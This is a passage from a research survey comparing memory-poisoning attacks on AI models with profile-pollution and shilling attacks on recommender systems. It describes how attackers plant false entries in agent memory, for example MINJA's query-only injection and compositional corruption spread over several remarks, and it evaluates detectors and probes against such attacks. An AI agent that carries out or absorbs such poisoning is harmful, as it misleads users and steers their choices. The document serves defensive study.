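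On YouTube, the seeds were videos whose viewers also tended to watch the target videos. One forged request told YouTube that the visitor had started a seed video, and another that the visitor had watched it for a long time. For Google, the researchers forged searches. One version of the attack exploited the influence of a user's last few searches, and the other the influence of the whole search history. On Amazon, they forged product views and searches. Most of the tests used fresh accounts with no history:

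| Service and target | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube: videos from popular channels | 100 channels | 100% |
| Google, recent searches: page already in the top ten | 846 | 44% moved up |
| Google, recent searches: page ranked 11 to 30 | 1,290 | 28% reached the top ten |
| Google, whole history: page already in the top ten | 4,959 | 17% moved up |
| Google, whole history: page ranked 11 to 30 | 11,020 | Under 1% reached the top ten |
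| Amazon: bestselling products | 3,200 | About 78% appeared on the home page |

The rates for Google's whole-history version are generous, because the researchers tried 25 sets of search terms for each page and counted a success if any set worked. On Amazon, some categories fell below the average. Only 5% of gift cards and 25% of films and television programmes appeared, and less popular products were harder to promote.

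Real users were somewhat better protected. Of 22 volunteers with long YouTube histories, 14 saw a target video beside each of the three videos they chose to watch. Among the ten who shared their histories, the attack tended to work less often on longer histories, although it worked nearly 80% of the time on one account with almost 3,500 views. On Google, the researchers repeated their successful attacks on ten volunteers' accounts, and 97.1% of the recent-search attacks and 77.8% of the whole-history attacks still worked.

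The effects also lasted for different lengths of time. Pollution of recent searches wore off after four queries or ten minutes, whichever came first. Of 100 tested pages that the whole-history attack had promoted, 72 kept their higher rank after 60 more searches. An assistant's memory can similarly hold a planted preference briefly in the current conversation or much longer in the store.

Xing and colleagues also combined pollution with something close to shilling. The two videos on their new YouTube channel had no viewers in common with each other or with any other video, so the researchers recruited volunteers to watch them in sequence. Fewer than 70 views of each were enough for YouTube to link the videos, and one could then serve as a seed for the other.

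The "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found use nearly the same trick as Xing and colleagues' attack, except that the visitor has to click a button rather than just visit the page. Xing and colleagues suggest that a service could defend itself by rejecting any request that lacks a token it issued, but it would then lose the information about users that it gathers from other websites. Similarly, an assistant that refused to learn from anything outside the chat box would be safer but less useful.

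### One strong signal or many weak ones

Website owners can profit from pollution too. In *Your Online Interests*, Meng, Xing and colleagues (2014) studied owners who change their visitors' advertising profiles to show them adverts that pay more. The owner's page loads other websites in hidden frames, and the advertising exchange records each one as a visit by the user.

The researchers replayed a week of browsing by 619 real people, polluted one copy of each person's profile once and left another copy clean. They then sent both copies to a test page every hour for 50 hours and recorded the adverts from DoubleClick, a large advertising exchange.

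The results depended on how advertisers chose their audience. In re-marketing, an advertiser targets people who have visited its site. Loading one such site raised that campaign's share of all adverts from about 2% to an average of 56%, and to 74% in the best case. With five sites, the average was 88%. In behavioural targeting, the exchange infers broad interests from many visits. The largest gain for a category was about 12 percentage points, though the effect lasted for the whole 50 hours. Meng and colleagues estimated from published price indexes, rather than actual earnings, that pollution could raise a website's advertising revenue by 33% on average.

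Re-marketing is a good precedent for a memory made of separate saved facts. One visit puts a person on the advertiser's list, whatever they browsed before. A note that the user prefers Brand X could have a similar effect, because it states a conclusion that a behavioural profile would need many visits to support. A summary of hundreds of chats should be more like behavioural targeting and harder to change with one false claim, but none of these experiments tested that.

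### The recommender stays the same

The difference between pollution and shilling is clearest in the mathematics of Yue, He and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction*. A sequential recommender $f$ takes a person's history $x$, in order, and predicts what they will want next. Let $E_t$ measure how prominently it recommends a target item $t$. A polluter looks for items $z$ to add to the end of one person's history:

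$$z^* = \arg\max_z E_t\big(f([x; z])\big)$$

A shill looks for a set of fake histories $Z$ to add to the real ones, $X$. The operator then trains a new recommender $f'$ on the mixture:

$$Z^* = \arg\max_Z \sum_i E_t\big(f'(x^{(i)})\big), \quad \text{where } f' \text{ minimises the training error on } X \cup Z$$

Pollution changes the input to $f$, whereas shilling changes $f$ itself. Memory poisoning changes only the stored entries that the generator $G$ receives and leaves the language model itself unchanged, so it has the form of the first equation. It needs no retraining and can take effect in the next conversation.

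Yue and colleagues tried both attacks on three recommenders that they could query but not inspect. They trained a copy of each from its answers and used the copy to calculate which items to add. Their score is 1 if the target comes first, falls towards 0.3 for tenth place and is 0 below that, in a list of 101 items. These are the ranges over the three recommenders for popular targets:

| Data | Before | After adding items to the user's own history | After adding 1% fake users |
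|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens films | 0.20–0.22 | 0.97–0.99 (10 items) | 0.21–0.35 |
| Steam games | 0.31–0.33 | 0.71–0.85 (2 items) | 0.32–0.35 |
| Amazon beauty products | 0.25–0.26 | 0.52–0.83 (2 items) | 0.36–0.48 |

The comparison is a little unfair to shilling, because the fake users had to promote a whole group of targets while the polluter promoted one at a time. The polluter also had to change every victim's history, which Yue and colleagues assumed malware could do. Unpopular items were also harder to promote, and on the Steam data the least popular games scored between 0 and 0.16 after pollution. Even so, adding ten items to the end of film histories that averaged 166 entries was enough to put a popular target at or near the top.

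An attacker can replace items as well as add them. Yue, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Substitution-Based Profile Pollution Attacks on Sequential Recommenders*, let the attacker change at most $z$ entries in a history, and required each new item to be similar to the one it replaced:

$$\text{Hamming}(x, x') \le z, \qquad \text{CosSim}(x_i, x'_i) \ge \tau$$

The first condition counts the altered positions, and the second sets a minimum similarity $\tau$ between the numbers that represent the old and new items. The attack finds the entries where a change would affect the recommendation most, then replaces them with similar items that shift it in the direction the attacker wants. The attack greatly reduced accuracy, but training the recommender on slightly altered histories cut the effect by more than half on several datasets. The attacker in these tests knew the recommender's internal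 numbers, which few outsiders would know. The nearest equivalent in an assistant is a false claim that leads the memory system to overwrite a true one, leaving no contradiction to notice.

Later work has continued in both directions. *Precision Profile Pollution Attack on Sequential Recommenders via Influence Function* (2024) still targets individual users, and distinguishes attacks that inject false information from those that replace part of a history. *Potent but Stealthy* (2025) changes a few entries in some real users' histories before the recommender trains on them. The attacker needs no fake accounts, but the altered histories can affect what the recommender suggests to every user.

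Memory poisoning also removes the main obstacle to profile pollution, which is that an attacker needs malware or a forged request to write to someone's history. An assistant reads the attacker's page as part of its normal operation and may write the false entry to memory itself.

### Models learned from many people

Shilling is a better guide where an assistant learns about one person from the choices of others. *Reward factorisation* is such a method. It gives each possible answer a score, or reward, that depends on the user. PReF, by Shenfeld and colleagues, and LoRe, by Bose and colleagues, are two versions from 2025. In both, the reward that user $u$ would give answer $y$ to request $x$ is a weighted sum:

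$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_k w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

All users share the components $\phi_k$, each of which scores some quality of an answer, and each user has personal weights $w_{u,k}$. The system learns the components from many people's choices between pairs of answers. It then fits a new user's weights from a few of their own choices, about ten in PReF. This is close to matrix factorisation, with answers in place of films.

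Suppose that one component rewards practical detail. Brand X's marketers open many accounts, consistently choose detailed answers and, among those, choose the ones that name their drink. After training, the component might give an answer 0.4 extra points for naming Brand X. If Ann likes detail and her weight on that component is 1.5, the answer gains 0.6 points from her. In the usual model of such choices, the chance that $u$ prefers $y$ to $y'$ is

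$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_u(x,y) - r_u(x,y'))}}$$

so two otherwise equal answers go from an even split to about 65% in favour of the one that names Brand X. Someone with a weight of 0.2 would hardly be affected, at 52%. In effect this is a segment attack on people who like detail, and Ann has never expressed a view on drinks.

The numbers are invented, and the example is inferred from attacks on matrix factorisation, not from a test on PReF or LoRe. If the inference is right, tools from recommender security should help, because the fake accounts are separate from Ann's and there can be the honest majority that many of those tools require. If users' own devices did part of the training, an attacker could send doctored model updates instead of fake choices, which Wang and colleagues call model poisoning. The personal weights are also open to pollution, since an attacker could change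 them considerably by altering two or three of Ann's ten choices.

### Memories with several authors

Some agents keep one memory for many users. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) introduced MINJA, an attack in which an ordinary user plants records that mislead the agent when it later serves somebody else. The attacker needs no direct access to the memory. They ask questions with an added prompt that leads the agent to write reasoning steps towards the answer they want, then shorten the prompt over several queries until the saved records look normal.

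This attack resembles shilling because a stranger's entries share a memory with the victim's, but its success rates vary widely. *MEMSAD* (2026) tested MINJA in a memory of 1,000 entries, and only 14% of queries retrieved the planted records. The attack succeeded 17% of the time with GPT-2, an old model without safety training, and never with GPT-4o-mini. A projection from the original results had suggested 76%. Neither model is recent, so these figures are better evidence that a large memory makes the attack less effective than that current models resist it.

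Of the attacks on an assistant's memory, a coordinated one is most like shilling. Deshmukh and Das, in *MemShield*, consider an attacker who controls a few accounts or a data feed and uses them to add entries that steer the agent over many sessions. They argue that the coordination shows in the entries' metadata even when the text of each entry looks innocent. Coordination can expose groups of fake customers in a similar way.

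A team of agents can share a memory too. *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) describes a design that saves the full record of a task only if the team's final answer was correct. For each new task, every agent receives the three most similar records, word for word, as examples of past success. Because only the answer is checked, a hostile member could presumably help the team succeed and still leave a misleading remark in the record. Shilling has no real counterpart to this filter, since recommenders don't usually check whether a rating was right before using it.

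Attackers can also spread one false message over several entries, which *MemPoison* calls compositional corruption. In its example, an attacker says in three separate remarks that a company has two places to run its software, that the new one is faster, and that it has a certain web address, which belongs to the attacker. Each remark would pass a check on its own, and the harm comes when an agent retrieves all three and draws the obvious conclusion. *MemIncept* generates sets of harmless-looking queries that together bias an agent, and the Mem-Collusion attack also combines innocent-looking fragments.

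The marketers of Brand X could plant one note saying that the household is avoiding sugar and another saying that Brand X is the only sugar-free cola at the local shop. Neither note records a preference for Brand X, but an assistant with both could easily put it on the shopping list. Fake profiles in a shilling attack also work together, and a defender who examines them one at a time may miss the group. But the effects of fake ratings add up, so removing a tenth of them leaves most of the effect. The assistant needs both cola notes to infer that it should buy Brand X, so deleting either one would probably stop the attack.

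## Can the statistics that expose fake profiles expose a planted preference?

Shilling detectors look for accounts whose ratings differ from those of real customers. A typical detector scores each account on how its ratings compare with everyone else's, and the operator removes the most suspicious accounts. Researchers judge a detector by its *recall*, the share of fakes it catches, and its *precision*, the share of flagged accounts that are fake. Many also report the false-alarm rate, the share of real customers the detector flags.

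### Scoring one customer at a time

The oldest of these scores is *rating deviation from mean agreement*, or RDMA. Chirita, Nejdl and Zamfir proposed it in 2005, according to Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *A Novel Kalman Filter Based Shilling Attack Detection Algorithm*. It measures how far a customer's ratings are from the average and gives more weight to items that few people have rated. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2015), in *Shilling Attacks Detection in Recommender Systems Based on Target Item Analysis*, write it as

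$$\text{RDMA}_u = \frac{1}{N_u} \sum_{i=1}^{N_u} \frac{|r_{u,i} - \bar r_i|}{NR_i}$$

where $N_u$ is the number of items that user $u$ has rated, $\bar r_i$ is item $i$'s average rating and $NR_i$ is the number of ratings it has received. The weighting makes sense because an attacker usually pushes a product that few people have rated.

The next table shows this calculation for an honest customer, Ben, and a fake customer promoting Brand X. The numbers are invented. Each "term" is the deviation from the average divided by the number of ratings.

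| Drink | Average | Number of ratings | Ben's rating | Ben's term | Fake's rating | Fake's term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous cola A | 4.0 | 500 | 5 | 0.00200 | 4 | 0 |
| Famous cola B | 3.5 | 400 | 3 | 0.00125 | 4 | 0.00125 |
| Lemonade | 3.0 | 100 | 4 | 0.01000 | 3 | 0 |
| Ginger beer | 3.5 | 20 | 4 | 0.02500 | | |
| Brand X | 2.0 | 10 | | | 5 | 0.30000 |
| **RDMA** | | | | **0.0096** | | **0.0753** |

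The fake profile scores about eight times as high as Ben, almost entirely because of its rating for Brand X. But a real customer who loved Brand X would have the same large term in their score.

RDMA can also fail when the attack is large. If the marketer adds 20 more copies of the same fake, Brand X has 30 ratings and an average of 4.0, so a 5 is no longer far from the average. Each fake's RDMA falls to 0.0086, slightly below Ben's new score of 0.0091.

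*Degree of similarity with top neighbours*, or DegSim, is the average correlation between a user and the $k$ users most like them:

$$\text{DegSim}_u = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{v=1}^{k} W_{uv}$$

Here $W_{uv}$ is the correlation between the ratings of users $u$ and $v$. Chirita and colleagues expected fakes to score high, because a profile has to resemble many customers to influence them. For random and average attacks, Zhou and colleagues looked for low scores instead, because they expected a fake that rates randomly chosen films to have little in common with anyone. Either can be right, depending on how the attacker chooses the filler items. For bandwagon and segment attacks, Zhou and colleagues modified the score so that both unusually high and unusually low similarity counted as suspicious.

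A third score, profile-length variance, compares the number of items a user has rated, $n_u$, with the average number, $\bar n$:

$$\text{LengthVar}_u = \frac{|n_u - \bar n|}{\sum_v (n_v - \bar n)^2}$$

*Item Anomaly Detection Based on Dynamic Partition for Time Series* (2015) credits Burke and colleagues with a score based on how many items a user has rated. Few people would rate thousands of products, so this score would have exposed Lam and Riedl's fake users, but an attacker can avoid detection by rating an ordinary number of items.

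### How well these scores work

Published results can look almost perfect. Zhou and colleagues tested a detector on 943 MovieLens users. It first picked out suspects with a fairly high RDMA and a fairly low DegSim, using generous thresholds to avoid missing fakes. If more than six suspects had given the same film the top rating, it flagged those suspects. (For nuke attacks, it counted the lowest rating instead.) Against random attacks with 20 to 200 fakes, each rating 3% of the films, it caught every fake. It wrongly flagged at most 0.003% of real users in push attacks and 0.08% in nuke attacks.

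This test suited the detector because every fake gave the target the most extreme rating. *Defending Grey Attacks by Exploiting Wavelet Analysis in Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (Yang, 2015) describes "grey" attacks, in which the fakes rate the target one step less extremely, for example with a 4 instead of a 5. A detector that counts top ratings would miss them. Yang also reviewed earlier detectors and found that many performed poorly when there were few fakes or each fake rated few items.

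A detector can catch most of the fake profiles from one type of attack and none from another. Zhou and colleagues compared their detector with an older one that learns a compressed description of the ratings. In tests with 100 fake profiles that each rated 500 films, the older detector caught 93.1% of those made by the random attack and none made by the average attack.

Other detectors look for attacked items rather than suspicious customers. Liu and colleagues divided 215 days of MovieLens ratings into four-day blocks and predicted each film's ratings in the next block. Their detector raised an alarm only when a film received both unusually many ratings and unusually extreme ones, because a burst of ordinary ratings may only mean that a film has become popular, and a few extreme ratings may be chance. The detector then flagged the users who had given the extreme ratings. Its precision was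 above 80% on random and average push attacks in which the fake profiles rated 5% of the films. It did worse on bandwagon attacks, particularly small ones.

### Looking for customers who share no pattern

Mehta (2007), in *Unsupervised Shilling Detection for Collaborative Filtering*, complained that existing detectors had low precision and needed a lot of training data. He proposed simpler statistical methods that could work without labelled examples of fake profiles. Mehta and Nejdl (2009) developed the approach further in *Unsupervised strategies for shilling detection and robust collaborative filtering*. Their best-known method uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a table of numbers.

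The method first rescales each user's ratings to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Write $z_{u,i}$ for the rescaled rating of item $i$ by user $u$, and $m$ for the number of items. The covariance between users $u$ and $v$ is then

$$C_{uv} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_{u,i}\, z_{v,i}$$

The leading components of the matrix $C$ are its main shared patterns. One might separate horror fans from people who avoid horror. Each component $j$ gives user $u$ a weight $a_{j,u}$, which shows how strongly that user contributes to the pattern. The method adds up the squared weights over the first few components, usually about three, and flags the users with the lowest totals:

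$$s_u = \sum_{j=1}^{q} a_{j,u}^2$$

Real customers tend to share tastes with some other customers. A fake profile full of random ratings shares little with anyone except the other fakes, so it contributes little to the main patterns in the ratings.

PCA ranks users, but the operator still has to decide how many to flag. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *Detection Of Shilling Attack In Collaborative Filtering Recommender System*, point out that the method performs worse when the number of fakes is unknown, as it would be on a real site. *A novel clustered-based detection method for shilling attack in private environments* (2024) adds that PCA can't handle blank cells, which make up most of a ratings matrix. An operator can fill the blanks with a neutral value, but then much of the table consists of ratings that no user gave.

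Mehta reported high accuracy for the PCA method, but it did much worse when Wang, Ye and colleagues (2023) tested six detectors on five types of attack in *RecAD*. It caught none of the fakes made by the random and segment attacks, and at most 6% of the others. BayesDetector, which had learned from labelled real and fake users, caught about 90% of the fakes in every attack, with a precision of about 90%.

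That precision depends on how many of the users in the test were fake. The rates published in *RecAD* imply that fakes made up about 39% of users in the tests of BayesDetector, but only about 5% in the tests of PCA. If only 5% of users were fake, and BayesDetector caught fakes and wrongly flagged real users at the same rates as in its own tests, just under half of its flags would be right.

### Attacks that look normal, and a better test

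Researchers soon learned to design fakes that evade PCA. At ACM RecSys 2009, Cheng and Hurley described an attack whose fake profiles have little in common with one another, which removes the similarity that PCA detection relies on. Hurley, Cheng and Zhang also argued there that an attacker can evade all the detectors proposed until then and still influence recommendations. A simple way is to choose filler items only from the most popular products. Real customers mostly rate popular products too, so the fakes fit the main patterns better.

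Hurley and colleagues also had an answer to their own attack. They built detectors on Neyman-Pearson theory, which compares how likely a profile $x$ would be if it were fake with how likely it would be if it were real:

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p(x \mid \text{fake})}{p(x \mid \text{real})}$$

The detector flags the profile when this *likelihood ratio* exceeds a chosen threshold. If both probabilities are correct, no other test with the same false-alarm rate can catch more fakes.

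For example, suppose 50% of real customers have rated a famous cola and 1% have rated an obscure tonic water. An attacker picks filler items at random, so each fake profile has a 5% chance of rating each drink. If the two choices are independent, a profile that includes the tonic but not the cola has a likelihood ratio of $(0.05/0.01) \times (0.95/0.50) = 9.5$, which is fairly strong evidence of a fake. But if the attacker switches to popular filler items, the probabilities for fakes are wrong and the operator needs a new model of the attack.

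Hurley and colleagues left open whether an attacker could make effective fakes that are statistically identical to real customers. Language models may have brought attackers closer to doing so, since detectors missed most of AGAS's fake accounts.

### What a single memory lacks

Now suppose that a defender has only one user's preference memory, with 500 entries, and that one of them is the planted claim about Brand X. Most of these statistics have nothing to work with:

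| Method | What it compares | What is missing from one person's memory |
|---|---|---|
| RDMA | A rating with the item's average | A common scale and other people's ratings |
| DegSim | A user with the most similar users | Other users |
| Profile-length variance | The length of a profile with the usual length | Other profiles, and one extra entry hardly changes the length |
| PCA | A user with patterns shared by many users | Other users |
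| Counting top ratings | How many suspects rated the same item | A group, because one planted entry can be enough |
| Likelihood ratio | How likely the data would be if fake or real | Only the two models, which a provider could learn elsewhere |

A long memory contains many entries, so a defender could try treating them as the population. A version of DegSim could measure how similar an entry is to its nearest neighbours in the same memory, using the lists of numbers that many retrievers already use to compare meanings. The planted claim would stand out if the user had never mentioned drinks.

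However, so would the user's first mention of a nut allergy. A PCA-style test would have the same problem, because it would flag the entries that contribute least to the main themes of the user's life. These may be exactly the facts that an assistant should not lose. If the user often talks about drinks, on the other hand, the false claim would look normal. Such a test measures how unusual an entry is, which says little about whether it is true, and it would also flag genuine changes in what the user wants. (This is an inference from how the statistics work, not a result from a test on assistants.)

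The likelihood ratio is the most promising of these tools because a provider can use it to assess an entry without a comparison with other users. The provider could train a classifier on many examples of hostile and harmless text, then apply it to one document or one new entry at a time. The classifier would in effect estimate the ratio from the wording. Existing detectors for prompt injection already work roughly like this.

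### Detectors tried on memory attacks

In the MPBench study, Dash and colleagues tested whether four defences against prompt injection would also catch memory poisoning. They then retrained or adapted three of them using examples of memory attacks. The last column of the table below, calculated from the published rates, shows the share of alarms that would be correct if one document in 1,000 were poisoned.

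| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms | Alarms that would be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 0.33% | 10% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 53.33% | 0.04% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 45.00% | 0.1% |
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 1.00% | 6% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.67% | 5.33% | 0.9% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.00% | 8.67% | 0.7% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.60% | 2.67% | 2% |

PromptArmor, which uses a large language model to inspect the text, had the best overall balance. DataFilter flagged harmless inputs more than twice as often as hostile ones.

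All four detectors did much worse on weak-signal attacks, which contain no command. PromptArmor caught 84.44% of the strong-signal attacks and 42.50% of the weak-signal ones. PIGuard caught 51.67% and 18.34%, respectively.

Retraining raised PIGuard's detection rate on weak-signal attacks to 46.66%, the highest of any detector tested, but also produced about 16 times as many false alarms. Adapting PromptArmor slightly lowered its detection rate and slightly increased its false alarms. Dash and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in the approach rather than in the training data, since a plausible false statement, such as an invented company procedure, has no suspicious wording to find and can look exactly like a true one.

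### Why most alarms would be false

PromptArmor's false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but an assistant reads far more harmless documents than hostile ones. The true proportion is unknown, so take one poisoned document in 1,000 as an illustration. Out of 100,000 documents, 100 are then poisoned and PromptArmor catches about 68 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 clean documents, which is 999. Only 68 of its 1,067 alarms are correct:

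$$\frac{0.6767 \times 0.001}{0.6767 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} \approx 0.063$$

A user whose assistant reads 20 documents a day would get a false warning about every five days and a correct one about every ten weeks. Most people would probably start to ignore the warnings.

Even the 6% is uncertain. The published percentages fit a test with 300 hostile and 300 harmless inputs, in which case the 1% is only three false alarms. With so few, the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%, which would put the share of correct alarms anywhere from about 25% down to 2%. The evidence for PIGuard's apparent advantage in the table is weaker still, because its 0.33% would be a single false alarm.

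How much false alarms matter depends on what the assistant does after one. If it only declines to save anything from the flagged document, the user may lose one useful memory. If it refuses to read the document or interrupts the user, the same error rate is much harder to accept.

The same calculation shows how much more evidence a defender would need. The odds that a flagged document is poisoned are the odds before the alarm multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the alarm:

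$$\frac{1}{999} \times \frac{0.6767}{0.01} \approx 0.068$$

An alarm from PromptArmor multiplies the odds of poisoning by about 68. To reach even odds, the defender would need a second, independent sign that is about 15 times as common with poisoned documents as with clean ones. Another detector that looks for similar wording would not be independent, because it would tend to make the same mistakes as PromptArmor.

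### Reading the model's internal state

Further evidence comes from the language model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces while the model processes a document. Pulipaka and colleagues averaged these numbers over each document and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell poisoned documents from clean ones. They used PCA to compress the activations before classification.

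Pulipaka and colleagues measured the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen poisoned document higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe would score 1. The best single-layer probes scored between 0.93 and 0.99 across six models, and as few as 125 training documents were enough to exceed 0.95. Probes on the middle and later layers separated poisoned from clean documents most clearly. The researchers take this as a sign that the probes respond to how the model processes the attack, and not only to unusual words in the text.

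These scores are probably higher than any the MPBench detectors reached, but a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that most alarms are correct. Suppose the probe's scores for clean and poisoned documents follow two bell curves of equal width, and the provider sets the threshold so that only one clean document in 1,000 triggers an alarm. A probe with an AUROC of 0.99 would then catch about 58% of the poisoned documents, and one with 0.93 would catch about 16%. If one document in 1,000 were poisoned, about 37% of the first probe's alarms and 14% of the second's would be correct. Both figures are well above 6%, but most of the better probe's alarms would still be false.

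A probe also works only for someone who can read the model's activations. The provider can do this, but a company that rents the model through an online service usually can't.

Probes trained on one model don't transfer easily to another. When the researchers matched the models by their main patterns of variation, the transferred probes scored between 0.48 and 0.54, no better than guessing. Rotating one model's activations to align with the other's raised the scores to between 0.74 and 0.85 for nearly all pairs. Probes trained directly on the second model scored 0.77 to 0.88 in the same test, so most of the signal carried over. A provider would still have to redo the alignment whenever it released a new model.

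The same study measured attention, which is roughly how much weight a model gives to each part of its input. Models gave the hostile text more attention in attacks that succeeded than in attacks that failed, about 1.75 times as much for Qwen-3.6-35B. But GPT-OSS-20B also gave the hostile text some attention and never stored the false memory, so attention alone is not a reliable sign that an attack has worked.

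All of these tests used documents with a payload designed to make the assistant save something, so they give little reason to expect a probe to react to a false remark in an ordinary sentence. The text detectors also did worst on such remarks.

### What a provider could see across users

A provider holds the memories of millions of people, so by comparing users it could apply some of the old statistics that need a population and can't work on a single memory. This is an inference from shilling detection, and the numbers in the examples are invented.

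Suppose the assistants of 20 out of a million users save a preference for Brand X in a normal week, and 200 do in the week after the marketers publish their page. If users' preferences are independent, the weekly number should vary by only about $\sqrt{20}$, or 4 to 5, so chance can't explain the rise. If the page caused all 180 extra entries, 90% of that week's entries are false. That is far stronger evidence than a text detector's 6%, and it doesn't depend on how the page words its claim.

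Here the provider looks for a sudden change over time, as Liu and colleagues do, and for many suspects that favour the same item, as Zhou and colleagues do. The rise could still have an innocent cause, such as a popular television advert. Following Deshmukh and Das's argument about metadata, the provider could check whether the assistants had all read the same page just before saving the preference.

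The provider would have to match notes by meaning rather than exact wording, since assistants often rephrase what they save. An attacker could make this harder by wording the note differently for each visitor or by spreading the attack over several months. Counting would also miss an attack aimed at one person, because a false note about where a particular finance chief sends files would appear in only one memory.

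Comparing memories across users also puts their privacy at risk. A preference memory can reveal much more than a list of star ratings, and a system that searches everyone's memories for similar sentences could also search them for other things. Recommender researchers have faced a milder version of this problem. At ACM RecSys 2009, Shokri and colleagues proposed that users keep their real profiles on their own devices and mix in parts of similar people's profiles before uploading them. On Netflix data, this hid much of what each person had watched without making the recommendations much worse. But it would probably also hinder a shilling detector, because every honest profile would contain some ratings that its owner never gave.

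A provider could instead count entries without reading any one person's answer reliably. In a method called randomised response, each user's device answers a question such as "Does this memory contain a preference for Brand X?" It gives the true answer with probability $p$ and the opposite answer otherwise. No single answer proves much about a user, but the provider can correct the total for the known share of false answers. For $N$ users, when few of them hold the entry, the standard error of the corrected count is

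$$\frac{\sqrt{N\,p\,(1-p)}}{2p - 1}$$

With a million users and $p = 3/4$, the standard error is about 870. The 200 entries from the earlier example would be indistinguishable from noise, and the attack would need roughly 2,600 victims to reach three standard errors. A higher $p$ would make smaller attacks visible, but each answer would then reveal more about the person who gave it. The provider would also have to suspect Brand X before it could ask the question.

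## Can an assistant tell poisoning from a change of mind?

People change their minds, so an assistant can't treat every statement that contradicts its memory as an attack. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that has recorded its user's preference for detailed technical explanations. In week six, it reads a sentence saying the user now wants short summaries with no code. The user may have moved into management. They may want short answers for daily team meetings and long ones for design reviews, or they may have written the sentence sarcastically after an overlong reply. Or an attacker may have hidden it in a software project's README file, hoping the assistant will start pasting in code that nobody has reviewed.

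The assistant receives the same sentence in all four cases, but it should replace the old preference in the first, keep both preferences in the second, and save nothing in the other two.

A contradiction can also arise without an attacker if an assistant mistakes someone else's preferences for the user's. *Reglos* (2026), a memory agent, recorded those of a user's sister or colleague this way.

### How often preferences really change

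For *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) asked 160 people to rate their preferences over 13 weeks. These included six preferences that each person expected a planned new experience to affect. After 17.5% of the 470 experiences they analysed, two to five of those six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. An assistant that rejects everything that contradicts its memory will therefore soon be out of date. In the interviews for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), one user complained that their AI companion "still thinks I am very guarded" even when they spoke openly.

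Language models are poor at noticing such changes. HorizonBench, the test that Li and colleagues built, contains 4,245 multiple-choice questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversations. A life event changes some of a user's preferences, and the user mentions the event without stating the new preference. For example, a woman who liked Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now wants direct answers. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly, where guessing would score 20%. All 25 chose the outdated preference more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly. (The researchers kept only questions that five models had failed without the history, which lowers all the scores.)

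Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, scored 27% and 58% on 200 of these questions when given only the relevant conversations. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised Astra's score by 22 points and Argon's by 11. Assistants apparently depend on explicit statements to notice a change of mind, and an attacker can easily write one.

### A limit on simple rules

An assistant could use two simple clues to judge a claim that contradicts an old preference. *Recency* is the time since something last confirmed the old preference, and the *source channel* is how the new claim arrived, such as through the user's own messages or a retrieved document. Hossain and colleagues prove a limit on every rule that uses only these clues.

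Let $P_g$ be the distribution of the two clues among genuine changes, and $P_a$ their distribution among an attacker's claims. The total variation distance between them is

$$\text{TV}(P_g, P_a) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_x \left| P_g(x) - P_a(x) \right|$$

where $x$ runs over every combination of recency and channel. The distance is 0 if genuine and false claims have the same mix of clues, and 1 if they never share a combination. It is also the largest possible gap between the share of genuine claims that a rule accepts and the share of false claims that it accepts. Write $F$ for the rate at which the rule accepts false claims and $R$ for the rate at which it rejects genuine ones. The gap is then $(1 - R) - F$. If $\delta$ is the smallest distance that any permitted attacker can achieve, then against an attacker who comes that close,

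$$F + R \ge 1 - \delta$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of genuine changes arrive in the user's messages and 20% through documents, while the attacker splits false claims evenly between the two. If we ignore recency, the distance is $\frac{1}{2}(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3$. A rule that accepts only the user's messages lets in 50% of the false claims and rejects 20% of the genuine changes, and the sum of those rates, 70%, is the minimum.

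A stricter rule accepts fewer false claims but rejects more genuine ones. With $\delta = 0.3$, a rule that accepts 20% of false claims must reject at least 50% of genuine ones. If an attacker could imitate the clues perfectly, $\delta$ would be 0 and no rule of this kind would do better than tossing a coin.

Hossain and colleagues assume an attacker who knows how the defence works and sees the visible conversation with its timestamps and source labels. The attacker can choose the wording, the timing and which document or tool to corrupt, but can't impersonate the user, read the private memory or tamper with the user's answer to a question. The proof also assumes that the attacker's earlier actions don't affect what genuine changes of mind look like.

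The limit doesn't apply to a rule that also uses other evidence, such as the wording. In practice, the two clues may also be wrong. The error analysis in *MemTrace* (2026) found that when Mem0 updated a memory, it sometimes attached the wrong date or dropped details about the information's source.

To measure the limit, the researchers paired 480 attacks with 480 genuine changes on the same topic and at the same point in a conversation. The estimated distance was 0.335, so the two error rates had to add up to at least about 66%. A source filter, which accepts claims only from the user's channel, let in 20.8% of the false claims and rejected 45.6% of the genuine ones. Its total was already about 66%, so adding recency to the rule would not have lowered it on these pairs. The estimate holds only for the attacks the researchers wrote, and a cleverer attacker might imitate genuine changes more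 closely.

### What the history adds

Suppose two claims each arrive in a shared file and contradict the same stored preference, last confirmed 40 days earlier. One follows several conversations about the user's new management job, while nothing in the history leads up to the other. A rule based only on the source of a claim and the time since the preference was last confirmed has to treat them alike.

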